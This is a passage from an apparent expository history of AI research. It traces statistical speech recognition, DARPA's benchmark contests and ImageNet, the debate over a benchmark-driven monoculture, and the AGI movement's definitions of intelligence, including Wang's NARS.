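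After the letter, most American researchers left the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary. Frederick Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, instead treated speech recognition as a problem in Shannon's information theory. For each sentence a speaker might have said, a program using this approach multiplies the probability that people would say those words by the probability that the words would produce the recorded sounds. It then chooses the sentence with the highest result.

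Suppose the sounds after "a bowl of" fit "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream". The program will still choose "ice cream" if that phrase is thousands of times more common after those words. It can estimate the probabilities by counting words and sounds in large collections of text and recordings, so nobody has to write grammar rules for it.

Many AI researchers looked down on counting. Liberman remembers Ken Church, who later championed statistical methods, quoting one of his professors at MIT in the late 1970s: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

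Jelinek's group compared its algorithms on fixed sets of data and scored them automatically. This addressed Pierce's complaint about method, because the group could measure whether each change to a program lowered the error rate.

### The common task method

Accounts differ on who brought this practice to DARPA. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme there in 1986. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, say that another manager, Allen Sears, proposed the contests in 1985 and that Wayne organised the first one in 1987. In the common task method, as the practice became known, research groups compete on one benchmark and a neutral party scores their systems on unseen data. In DARPA's version, the winner would receive the grant, but everyone had to share their methods.

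The 1987 contest had two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University submitted a rule-based system, and BBN Technologies submitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical program of the kind Jelinek favored. The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined. John Makhoul, who helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering".

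The contest scored each system by the percentage of words it got right, which was a crude standard. A system that misses "not" in "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" gets six words out of seven, the same score as one that misses "The". Still, the score settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. Liberman thinks the method succeeded because it made the field easier to enter, gave researchers common goals, and proved that they were making gradual progress. DARPA could use that proof to justify paying for speech and language research for decades, even when the research had not yet led to a successful product.

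Benchmarks spread for reasons other than DARPA. *AI as a Sport*, by Orr and Kang (2024), and other histories trace benchmarking to well before the 1980s. Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in his 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and he mailed his data to other researchers. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), based on interviews with language researchers, suggests that the field's growth was another cause. Older participants remembered a small community where everybody knew everybody, DARPA's "patient money" came without required results, and people judged a demonstration by how much it astonished them. Many dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field had become too large to track progress through personal contacts.

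### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts, using the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits:

- a prediction problem, which in this case is to say which digit from 0 to 9 an image shows;
- a standard set of data, split into examples for training and examples for testing;
- a metric, such as the percentage of test images that a program identifies correctly;
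- a public leaderboard that ranks the programs by their scores.

The best programs now reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy on MNIST, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, so the benchmark is no longer much use for comparing methods.

For a program f and n test examples, the error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, f(xᵢ) is the program's answer, and ℓ is the penalty for that answer. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers.

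A program's test error is a good estimate of how often it would be wrong on new examples if the program has not been fitted to the test examples, if those examples are independent random draws from the same source as the new ones, and if there are enough of them. A lookup table made from the test answers fails the first condition. The second is not met when a school starts using a spam filter that was tested on a bank's email.

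The formula applies regardless of how f works, so f could be a set of rules, a table or a model of the brain. This is the purest form of the problem-solving framing, and it helped researchers in practice because they could not agree on what intelligence was. But it also let each team build a separate system for each benchmark, whereas Newell had wanted researchers to test one design on many tasks without changing it.

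### The ImageNet result

In the late 2000s, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to build a much larger collection of labelled pictures. She started with WordNet, a database of English words with about 20,000 noun categories, and wanted roughly a thousand images for each, according to Princeton Engineering. By 2010, Li, her students and a large group of paid online workers had compiled millions of images. The collection, ImageNet, became the basis of an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017.

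Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 90 breeds of dog. A program got a picture right if any of its five guesses matched the label. The best program of 2010 was wrong on 28.2 per cent of the pictures. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was wrong on 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. By 2015, the lowest error rate was 3.57 per cent.

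AlexNet learned by backpropagation. After each batch of pictures, the computer worked backwards through the network's layers to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed to the error, then changed each number slightly to reduce it. Backpropagation is one answer to the credit-assignment problem that Minsky raised in 1961, because it shows which of a program's many internal settings contributed to a mistake.

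Koch and Peterson stress that little of this was new. AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. Krizhevsky and his colleagues could train such a large network because they used graphics chips, originally designed for video games, and had 1.3 million labelled pictures.

Hardt and Recht (2021) argue in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that machine learning today is surprisingly similar to the pattern classification of the 1960s, which already dealt with prediction problems. A column in Communications of the ACM points out that the main approaches to AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics, and that until recently people usually called the revival of neural networks "machine learning" rather than AI. This history complicates the drift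 claim, because some of what looks like a field changing its aims was one research tradition replacing another.

### From scores to a monoculture

For their history, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches to AI. They conclude that benchmarks prepared the way for an "epistemic monoculture", a field in which nearly everyone pursues one approach, building ever larger neural networks, and judges it by one standard, accuracy.

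According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks first gave researchers comparable scores, which made funding easier to defend. Researchers then needed high scores to publish, and so to build a career. Once large networks were getting the best scores, money, equipment and skills became concentrated on them, and other approaches could no longer compete.

The claim about comparable scores is well supported, since even the crude word count of 1987 and 1988 identified the approach that later succeeded. The claim about funding is also well supported, though the evidence is less independent than it seems, because Liberman, who gives much the same account as Koch and Peterson, was one of their sources.

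Their evidence on publication is more mixed. They report that papers came to need a better score than the previous best to be accepted at the main machine learning venues, though such a score didn't guarantee acceptance. They also report that tables of final scores have largely replaced the once-common learning curve, a graph that shows how accuracy improves as a program receives more examples. Learning curves favored methods that learned from little data.

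But benchmarks had dominated machine learning for many years without producing a monoculture. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers moved between decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks, which were all fairly competitive. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to the small computers and datasets of the time, and to reviewers and theorists who still cared about simplicity and efficiency. If they are right, the field narrowed because researchers had both benchmarks and a method that kept improving as it was scaled up.

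Even now, a paper can get into a leading conference without reporting a high score. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) criticises the field for recognising two main kinds of paper, one that reports high scores from a large system and one that proves theorems about a simplified one. That range is still narrow, but it includes more than accuracy.

Koch and Peterson's count of papers also shows a less dramatic change than the word "monoculture" suggests. Work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly level. Those methods lost much of their share because the field was growing so fast, but people were still working on them.

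### Who changed direction

The evidence on careers is weaker. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest choice for a researcher is to take the best existing system and improve it slightly. This is plausible, and several of their interviewees agreed that companies work this way. But Koch and Peterson give no figures on who got hired.

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at these conferences until 2022. For each year, a language program scored from 0 to 100 how similar the titles and abstracts of a scientist's new papers were to those of earlier ones. Bao and colleagues measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among papers from the same conference and year.

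After AlexNet, scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work published more but had less influence. Ten more points of similarity to that work were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower. The loss of influence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew over the following years. Falling interest in the scientists' old topics explained only about a fifth of this loss.

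Scientists who had published the most, and those in long-established teams, changed direction least. Continuing with familiar work was the better way to keep publishing, which fits badly with the idea that career pressure pushed everyone into neural networks. The pressure seems to have worked through attention instead. Meanwhile, the topics of the two conferences moved steadily closer to those of ICLR, a conference founded in 2013 for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

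These results are correlations. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar scientists, the more persistent ones still published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in influence was only about one percentile point and could easily have been due to chance. They did not measure jobs or promotions, so the claim about hiring remains largely untested.

### Lock-in and the move to industry

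Once a method succeeds, people build tools that help it succeed again. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes how Google and Facebook wrote free software that made neural networks much easier to build, and how chip makers designed hardware for the calculations these networks need. Other methods benefited much less from this software and hardware.

Dotan and Milli argue that success also changed how researchers judged methods. They imagine two models, A, which is more accurate with few examples, and B, which is more accurate with many. The winner depends on how much data the contest's organisers provide. Neural networks usually behave like B, so when researchers made ImageNet the main test, they also chose the conditions in which neural networks do best. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power used for leading results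 doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

Benchmarks and neural networks may have strengthened each other in another way. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and how the networks were so hard to interpret that reviewers had little else to judge them by.

The need for data and computing power gave large companies more influence. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. They also cite their own earlier finding that companies and elite universities produced most of the benchmarks in use. A scientist at Apple told them that companies preferred larger models because a new idea might come to nothing, while more data and computation were sure to bring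 some improvement.

None of this proves that the field is stuck with an inferior method, because nobody has tested another approach with comparable money, data and hardware. Neural networks themselves overcame a similar disadvantage, and researchers have since abandoned some very successful types of network. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, soon displaced the dominant networks in language processing and later those in image recognition. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reported that transformers held the top five places on ImageNet.

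The history of these designs shows fairly clearly that researchers kept whatever raised the score, and that resemblance to the brain was not their main goal. Fishman and Hancox-Li use a 1998 list of six features that a network should have to resemble a brain. Networks of the time had two of them, and those of 2022 had hardly gained any. In the brain, for example, a cell's branches transform signals before the cell adds them up. A programmer could often imitate this by changing a single line of code, but few have bothered.

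Some researchers thought the field had lost something as a result of this. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners relied so much on trial and error. LeCun replied that sticking to methods people can explain when others work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

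Since 1994, researchers have held a regular contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became so accurate that Koch and Peterson consider the task solved. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The shape may be all that a drug designer needs, but Koch and Peterson maintain that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds into it.

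Koch and Peterson expected benchmarking to spread to other sciences through deep learning. *From inference to prediction* (2026) shows that deep learning and AI methods, at least, have spread. Since 2015, publications using them have grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad areas the paper covers. The use of logistic and linear regression, which researchers often choose to study how one factor is related to another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than their fields.

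### An unfashionable method wins

The best defence of benchmarks is that they twice rewarded methods that most experts had dismissed. Linguists looked down on hidden Markov models until 1988, and neural networks had a similar reputation two decades later. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a student who took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 recalls that the lecture and textbook gave the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which had more elegant mathematics.

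Reviewers who admired that mathematics could have found good reasons to reject a neural network that nobody knew how to analyse, but they could not dismiss a lead of 11 percentage points on images that everyone had agreed to use. A shared test also makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because they cannot pick the examples on which their system does well. Pierce had found this discipline missing in 1969.

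Dotan and Milli's objection still applies, since a smaller collection of pictures might have produced a different winner. But Li had not built ImageNet to help neural networks, and a method that uses large amounts of data well has a real advantage when photographs are plentiful. The comparison was a fair test of which method would be more useful, though it gave little evidence of which one learned more as people do, since a child does not need 1.3 million labelled pictures to recognise a dog.

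Textbooks advise researchers to keep test data hidden and use it only once, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested against it repeatedly. This is another apparent weakness of benchmarks, though it turned out to matter less than statisticians expected. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and adds that they should not have worked.

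A program can top a leaderboard without having learned anything. If 1,000 teams enter programs that guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will probably get at least 65 right. A larger test greatly reduces this danger. With 100,000 questions, about as many as the pictures in ImageNet's test set, the luckiest guesser would get only about 50.5 per cent. But some danger remains, because teams also see their scores and adjust their programs to raise them.

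To find out how much damage repeated testing on the same pictures had done, Recht and others collected a new set using ImageNet's original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that existing programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The newest and most accurate programs lost the least, although they were built after the most years of repeated testing. Recht and his colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences between the two sets of pictures rather than to years of adjusting programs to the old test.

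Although a benchmark can identify the better of two methods, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks can also reinforce social biases, that many depend on poorly rewarded labelling work, and that they give large companies an advantage.

### What a score can show

A low error rate on ImageNet is direct evidence of how well a model classifies pictures like those in ImageNet. People usually want to draw broader conclusions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the assumptions needed at each step. They borrow their approach from psychologists, who face the same problem in interpreting intelligence tests.

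A program's score usually changes when the pictures, categories or metric change, so a researcher cannot assume that the program would do equally well on other collections of pictures. Even slight changes to the images can sharply reduce accuracy. Rankings of programs are much more stable. When researchers tested 16 ImageNet programs on other image-sorting tasks, the order hardly changed. Six important learning algorithms also produced similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on a different collection, ImageNot. But ImageNot is about the same size as ImageNet, so this result does not show that the order would hold with little data.

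To draw a conclusion about image classification in general, a researcher must also assume that the contest captures what matters in that activity. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although around 20 per cent of the pictures could reasonably have several. The contest allows for this by giving a program five guesses and counting the answer as correct if any of them matches the label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan therefore gets full marks, while one that guesses two other types of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture also shows a mailbox and a street sign.

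Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which programs are better, but not about how accurate they would be on other data. The ranking may be enough for an engineer choosing between two methods, but a hospital that wants to know how often a program will miss a tumour has to test the program on its own patients.

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In 2017, sociologists held a contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. Researchers submitted 160 models, and all did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent or carer had lost a job. These scores show only what those models could do with that information. They don't establish that such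 outcomes are unpredictable, because the sample may have been too small or the surveys may have missed something important.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks, more than half of them published in 2023 or later. The problems included poorly documented data, test questions that had leaked into training data, companies that gamed their results, and tests that did not measure the abilities they were named for. Eriksson and colleagues found the studies by starting with well-known critiques and following their references, so the review is a good guide to what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

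The most ambitious use of a benchmark score is to infer general intelligence from it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers highlight and found that many are presented as measuring progress towards AGI, with little attention to whether they measure what their creators claim. The creators say they are testing knowledge or reasoning broadly, but most of the questions are about science and technical subjects, especially mathematics.

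Diaz-Rodriguez suggests a way to use experiments that does not depend on scores. Researchers should start with an idea about how a system learns, work out what they would observe if it were true, and design an experiment to test for it. One example is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and of their labels. If it works as intended, the network's output should change smoothly as one picture gradually turns into the other. A researcher can check this on a small network that would never win a contest, and will learn something about the network whatever the result.

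The experiment is close to the thinking-system framing because it tests an explanation of how a system behaves. Diaz-Rodriguez takes the examples from well-known papers published between 2018 and 2020, when the monoculture was already in place, according to Koch and Peterson. Researchers could therefore still study how networks learn and find an audience, even in a field that measured progress by accuracy.

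## The movement that named artificial general intelligence

While most AI researchers were competing on benchmarks, a few wanted to go back to building whole thinking machines. In 2001 they began a book about their designs, with Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as editors. Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined the term "artificial general intelligence" for its title in 2002, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023). Wang, who wrote a chapter, acknowledges that someone may have used the term earlier.

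In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that work on general intelligence had a bad reputation, like trying to build a perpetual motion machine. They opened with a remark from an interview with Minsky published in 1997: "No one has tried to make a thinking machine." The remark was an exaggeration, since their own introduction describes several attempts, including the General Problem Solver, Soar and Cyc. But they thought a better design could avoid the faults of these systems, such as the General Problem Solver's failure to learn anything.

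Goertzel and Pennachin wanted systems that had some understanding and control of themselves, could solve many kinds of complex problems, and could learn to solve problems that nobody had prepared them for. The term "artificial general intelligence" therefore covered both framings from the start, since self-understanding is a property of a thinking system and the range of problems it can solve is a matter of performance.

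According to Wang, the book came out in 2006, although its copyright date is 2007. About 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, so they started their own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and formed a society. Many of them regarded AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because "AI" had come to mean work on specific problems.

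### Calls from inside mainstream AI

Some prominent members of the mainstream were making similar complaints. Ronald Brachman, president of the main American society for AI, argued in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2006) that a once unified field had become a loose collection of specialties whose researchers took little interest in one another's work. Lighthill had predicted roughly this in 1973 and had not thought it a bad thing. Brachman was concerned because he believed that intelligent behaviour comes from many parts working together, none of which is intelligent alone, and that nobody would study how the parts interact if every researcher studied only one.

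Goertzel and Pennachin also argued that the best way to build one part of a mind on its own may be quite different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. A spam filter's memory only has to record which words appear in spam. In a machine that also plans and holds conversations, the memory would have to store information in a form that all the other parts could use.

In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to mistakenly redefine AI. Under their definitions, humans did parts of the task that a program with human-level intelligence should do itself. He thought this was especially harmful to students.

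In 2005, Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. Researchers would measure progress by how many of the jobs people do could be performed by machines. Because the test measures performance, a company could in principle pass it with a thousand separate programs for a thousand jobs. Nilsson saw this and ruled it out. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports that he wanted researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs.

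Five of the original Dartmouth participants attended an anniversary conference there in July 2006. Pat Langley argued at the conference that AI needed to return to its roots in psychology, but Peter Norvig was more interested in what worked. By then, statistical programs could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, even though nobody on the research team spoke Arabic.

### Whose intelligence is it?

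Voss and Jovanović argue that in narrow AI, most of the intelligence is in the programmer or data scientist rather than in the program. People work out how to solve a problem, and the program carries out their solution. Voss and Jovanović call this external intelligence. A system with internal intelligence would acquire its own knowledge and skills and keep adapting as its circumstances and goals changed.

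One way to apply the distinction is to change the task and see whether the system adapts or people have to adapt it. DENDRAL could identify ketones because chemists had told it which peaks to look for, and when the group moved on to amines, people at first had to work out new rules. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and score new data by hand to use its technology in insurance. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

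The argument is strong for expert systems and for Deep Blue, whose designers took advice from a grandmaster on how to score positions. It is weaker for AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and taught itself to play well. Its programmers supplied a way of learning, but as Block pointed out, supplying general learning methods is different from supplying the answers.

Voss and Jovanović also object that systems of this kind stop learning when their training ends. This objection is separate, because a person who stopped learning at forty would still have acquired everything they knew through their own efforts. So a program can have internal intelligence in one sense and lack it in another, and the argument would be clearer if Voss and Jovanović distinguished the two.

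They also describe a "Narrow AI Trap" that even people trying to build AGI can fall into. A team that wants to show quick progress uses its own ingenuity to raise a score instead of making the system better at solving problems for itself. Voss runs a company that develops an alternative kind of AI, so he has an interest in saying that everyone else is on the wrong path. But the trap is real, and McCarthy had seen chess programmers fall into it.

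### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang gave the movement one of its most carefully developed definitions. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence: What it is, and what it should be* (2006), explains what this requires. The system must:

- work with a finite amount of time and memory;
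- accept new tasks at any moment;
- deal with them in real time;
- learn from its own experience.

For example, a guest might ask a new hotel employee whether the bus will be late while the phone is ringing and water is coming through the ceiling. The employee can't look up the correct response to all this and has no time to work it out, but can do something reasonable and handle it better next time.

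The definition excludes much of what computers do best. A program that alphabetizes a million names gets a perfect result, but it uses a method that people already know will work and has enough time to finish. Wang would call this computer science rather than AI. He even holds that a known method is always better than an intelligent system's solution, which is valuable only when nobody has such a method or the resources to run it.

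The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. An adaptive system therefore has no guarantee of being right. Wang argues that it should prefer the conclusions its experience best supports and change them when new evidence arrives.

Wang distinguishes what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and thinks only the second shows intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), S(t) is a system's problem-solving score at time t, and S′(t) is the rate at which that score changes. An ordinary program's score never changes, so its S′(t) is zero. A typical machine learning program improves during training and then levels off. Wang wants a system that keeps improving at a roughly steady rate.

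Suppose one machine scores 90 on a test today and 90 in a year, while another goes from 10 to 60. Wang would say that the first has more skill and the second more intelligence. People often treat skill and intelligence as the same thing, which Wang thinks does little harm when they compare humans, who start life with similar abilities. But a computer, unlike a person, may play excellent chess without having learned to.

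The rate of improvement is harder to measure than this example suggests. Raising a score from 10 to 20 may be much easier than raising it from 80 to 90, and a machine that reaches 100 cannot improve further on that test, however well it learns. Wang accepts that any test must use particular problems and that its results depend on which ones the tester chooses. He concludes that each test provides some evidence but none is conclusive.

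### NARS and its truth values

Wang's system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Its designers build in a language for expressing statements, rules for drawing conclusions from them, and a mechanism for selecting the next task, none of which is specific to a particular subject. All the system's knowledge of the world comes from experience and can be revised, whereas the Logic Theorist started from five fixed axioms.

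Since nothing is certain, NARS attaches two numbers to each statement. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence depends on how much evidence there is:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here w is the number of relevant cases, w⁺ is the number that support the statement, and k is a constant, usually 1.

Suppose the hotel uses NARS to evaluate the statement "families ask for a ground-floor room". Of the four families that have come so far, three asked for one. The frequency is 3/4 = 0.75, and the confidence is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

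The confidence shows how far the next case could move the frequency. If the fifth family asks for a ground-floor room, the frequency will rise to 4/5 = 0.8. If it doesn't, it will fall to 3/5 = 0.6. These results differ by 0.2, which is 1 minus the confidence. After 400 families, 300 of whom had asked, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be about 0.998, and one more family would hardly change the frequency. A probability of 0.75 alone would not distinguish these two cases.

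If a second hotel reports on six other families, three of whom asked for the ground floor, NARS can add the cases together, which gives six out of ten. The frequency falls to 0.6, but the confidence rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, because the estimate now rests on more evidence. Confidence never reaches 1, however much evidence the system collects, so new evidence can always change the estimate.

The arithmetic is simple because much of the work comes before it. Something has to decide that families are a useful category and that ground-floor rooms are worth tracking. Critics raised this difficulty about the General Problem Solver, and Wang's system has to address it by forming and revising its own concepts. It must also divide its limited time among many tasks, so it may give a rough answer quickly and a better one later.

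Wang wants a machine that starts out general-purpose, like a child, and becomes specialised as it develops, much as Turing suggested in 1950. He does not want it to treat every problem in the same way, as he thinks the General Problem Solver did. A version of NARS that spent years in a hotel would become good at hotel work without its designers having put that expertise into it.

### Five ways to define AI

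Wang thinks researchers have been pursuing at least five goals under the same name. Each goal is to reproduce a different aspect of human intelligence.

| Goal | What researchers try to reproduce | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of brain tissue | Close resemblance to a brain |
| Behaviour | How people act and talk | Programs for the Turing test | Judges cannot tell it from a person |
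| Capability | The ability to solve hard problems | Watson | High scores on those problems |
| Function | Abilities such as learning, planning and perception | Soar | It has every ability on an agreed list |
| Principle | A general rule of rational behaviour | NARS | It follows the rule |

Capability matches the problem-solving framing, while structure, function and principle are mostly about the system. Wang's classification therefore allows a more precise drift claim, that one of the five goals grew at the expense of the other four. He argues that the best way to reach one goal is usually a poor way to reach another. For example, a detailed copy of a brain might play chess very badly.

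The two framings differ less in practice than in the table. Wang observes that supporters of all these goals, except perhaps structure, test their systems by giving them tasks. They disagree about which tasks to choose and what success would prove.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Wang in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020). He pointed out that Wang had defined "intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence", and offered "computational cognition" as a better description of the field. On this view, AI is the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, including memory, emotion, language and perception as well as problem solving. Rapaport regards this view as continuing the conjecture in the Dartmouth proposal.

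Rapaport also rejected Wang's contrast between intelligence and ordinary computation. AI researchers have used heuristics from the beginning, and he defines a heuristic as an exact method for solving a slightly different problem, whose solution is good enough for the original one. A program can therefore follow a fixed method and still produce a useful answer that isn't perfect. This is a good objection to any claim that intelligent systems do not run on algorithms, but Wang accepts that each step NARS takes is algorithmic. He denies only that the system has a ready-made method for each kind of problem, and a fixed heuristic would not help it with a kind that was new to it.

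Rapaport was also less worried than Wang about AI splitting into separate subjects, because mathematics and physics have done so without much harm. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a mind has to see, remember and plan at the same time, while nobody has to combine optics, acoustics and nuclear physics into one working machine. Rapaport agreed that the parts of cognition must interact, but he thought separate modules with a central coordinator might be enough, an idea that Soar and similar systems are attempts to test.

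### Why the movement stayed small

In October 2009, a group of AGI researchers met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a shared plan. Adams and colleagues, who reported the outcome, thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. They wrote that there were "nearly as many different AGI architectures as there are researchers".

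Their plan listed 8 features of suitable tasks and environments and 12 requirements for a system, such as learning continually and taking on new tasks without reprogramming. They ordered their proposed tests by a child's development, from infancy to adulthood. But they presented the requirements only as a basis for discussion, and they had trouble agreeing on a starting point because each design assumed a different one.

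Members of the movement also suggested tests that anyone could understand. Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists this alongside Nilsson's employment test and a coffee test, which was inspired by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. These tests were too hard to be of much use at the time, because if every existing robot failed, the results couldn't show which design was the most promising.

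Some in the movement doubted that a shared test was possible. Wang holds that systems built on very different definitions of intelligence have no meaningful common measure. He compares versions of NARS partly by analysing their design, so a version with more inference rules counts as more intelligent, other things being equal. Voss likewise wrote in the 2007 book that his group cared more about how a system gained its abilities than about raw performance. Both positions follow from studying thinking systems, but they gave outsiders little reason to change their minds. Linguists had to take hidden Markov models seriously after losing to them in DARPA's contests, but nobody was similarly forced to take NARS seriously.

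Voss and Jovanović blame money and incentives. Academics need publications and companies need impressive demonstrations, while an early AGI system would do badly on existing benchmarks because it would be a beginner at everything. This explanation is plausible, but it would also protect a bad design from criticism. A system that learns well should eventually become good at something, and its makers could then show how little help they had given it. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in their book that none of its approaches had yet been "terribly successful". In 2012, Wang and Goertzel wrote in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of another collection, that the field still had no consensus on its aims or methods and that a shared attitude more or less held it together.

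Without shared tests, the movement could not show which of its designs was best, but that doesn't explain why no design did well enough to make the question urgent. Lack of money may be part of the reason, since nobody trained a system like NARS with anything near the resources that companies later spent on neural networks, but the designs may also have been wrong.

### How the name changed hands

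The name caught on much more widely than the research. Legg, who had helped to coin it, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with AGI as its goal. After 2012, Wang writes, several large companies described their deep learning results as steps towards AGI. When ChatGPT became popular, many people came to treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing and never heard of the alternatives. Researchers who had added a "G" because others had taken over "AI" lost their new name in much the same way.

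OpenAI's 2018 definition described systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's employment test without his condition that a single educable system should learn all the jobs. Wang uses "general" very differently, to describe a system that can try to solve any problem it can represent, even if it fails or nobody would pay for the result.

According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it built systems able to make at least $100 billion in profits. This is an odd definition of intelligence, because a system could stop being AGI when a competitor cut its prices, even if its abilities had not changed. The figure may still suit a contract, because accountants can check it.

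Goertzel and Nilsson had both proposed tests of performance before companies defined artificial general intelligence by performance. But most people in the movement had used such tests as evidence that a machine could learn in a general way, while a company that sells the machine's work cares about the performance itself.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should no longer organise their field around AGI. They describe six "traps", all of which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

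- People use the same word for different goals and believe that they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot prove anyone wrong.
- Researchers present choices about what society should value as purely technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field adopts.
- Researchers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- The people a technology will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

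They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them in different ways, and include more people in choosing them.

The history of the term supports the complaint about false agreement. Within about twenty years, "AGI" has referred to a system that understands itself, one that adapts despite having too little knowledge, one that does most paid work, and one that earns $100 billion. Someone who reads that AGI is five years away cannot tell which of these to expect.

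The complaint about generality also has some force, since generality makes testing harder, though not impossible. An engineer can test a spam filter on the kind of email it will receive, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no normal operating conditions. Hotels face a similar difficulty when they hire people. They cannot test an applicant on every possible emergency, so they check references, watch how the new employee copes for a few weeks, and limit what the employee can do unsupervised.

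Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have less evidence that AGI is to blame for the other problems. Researchers were chasing benchmark scores long before companies began talking about AGI, and some of the worst excesses of the expert-systems boom came from selling very narrow products. The paper shows that these problems exist and gives reasons why AGI might make them worse, but it doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with other AI research.

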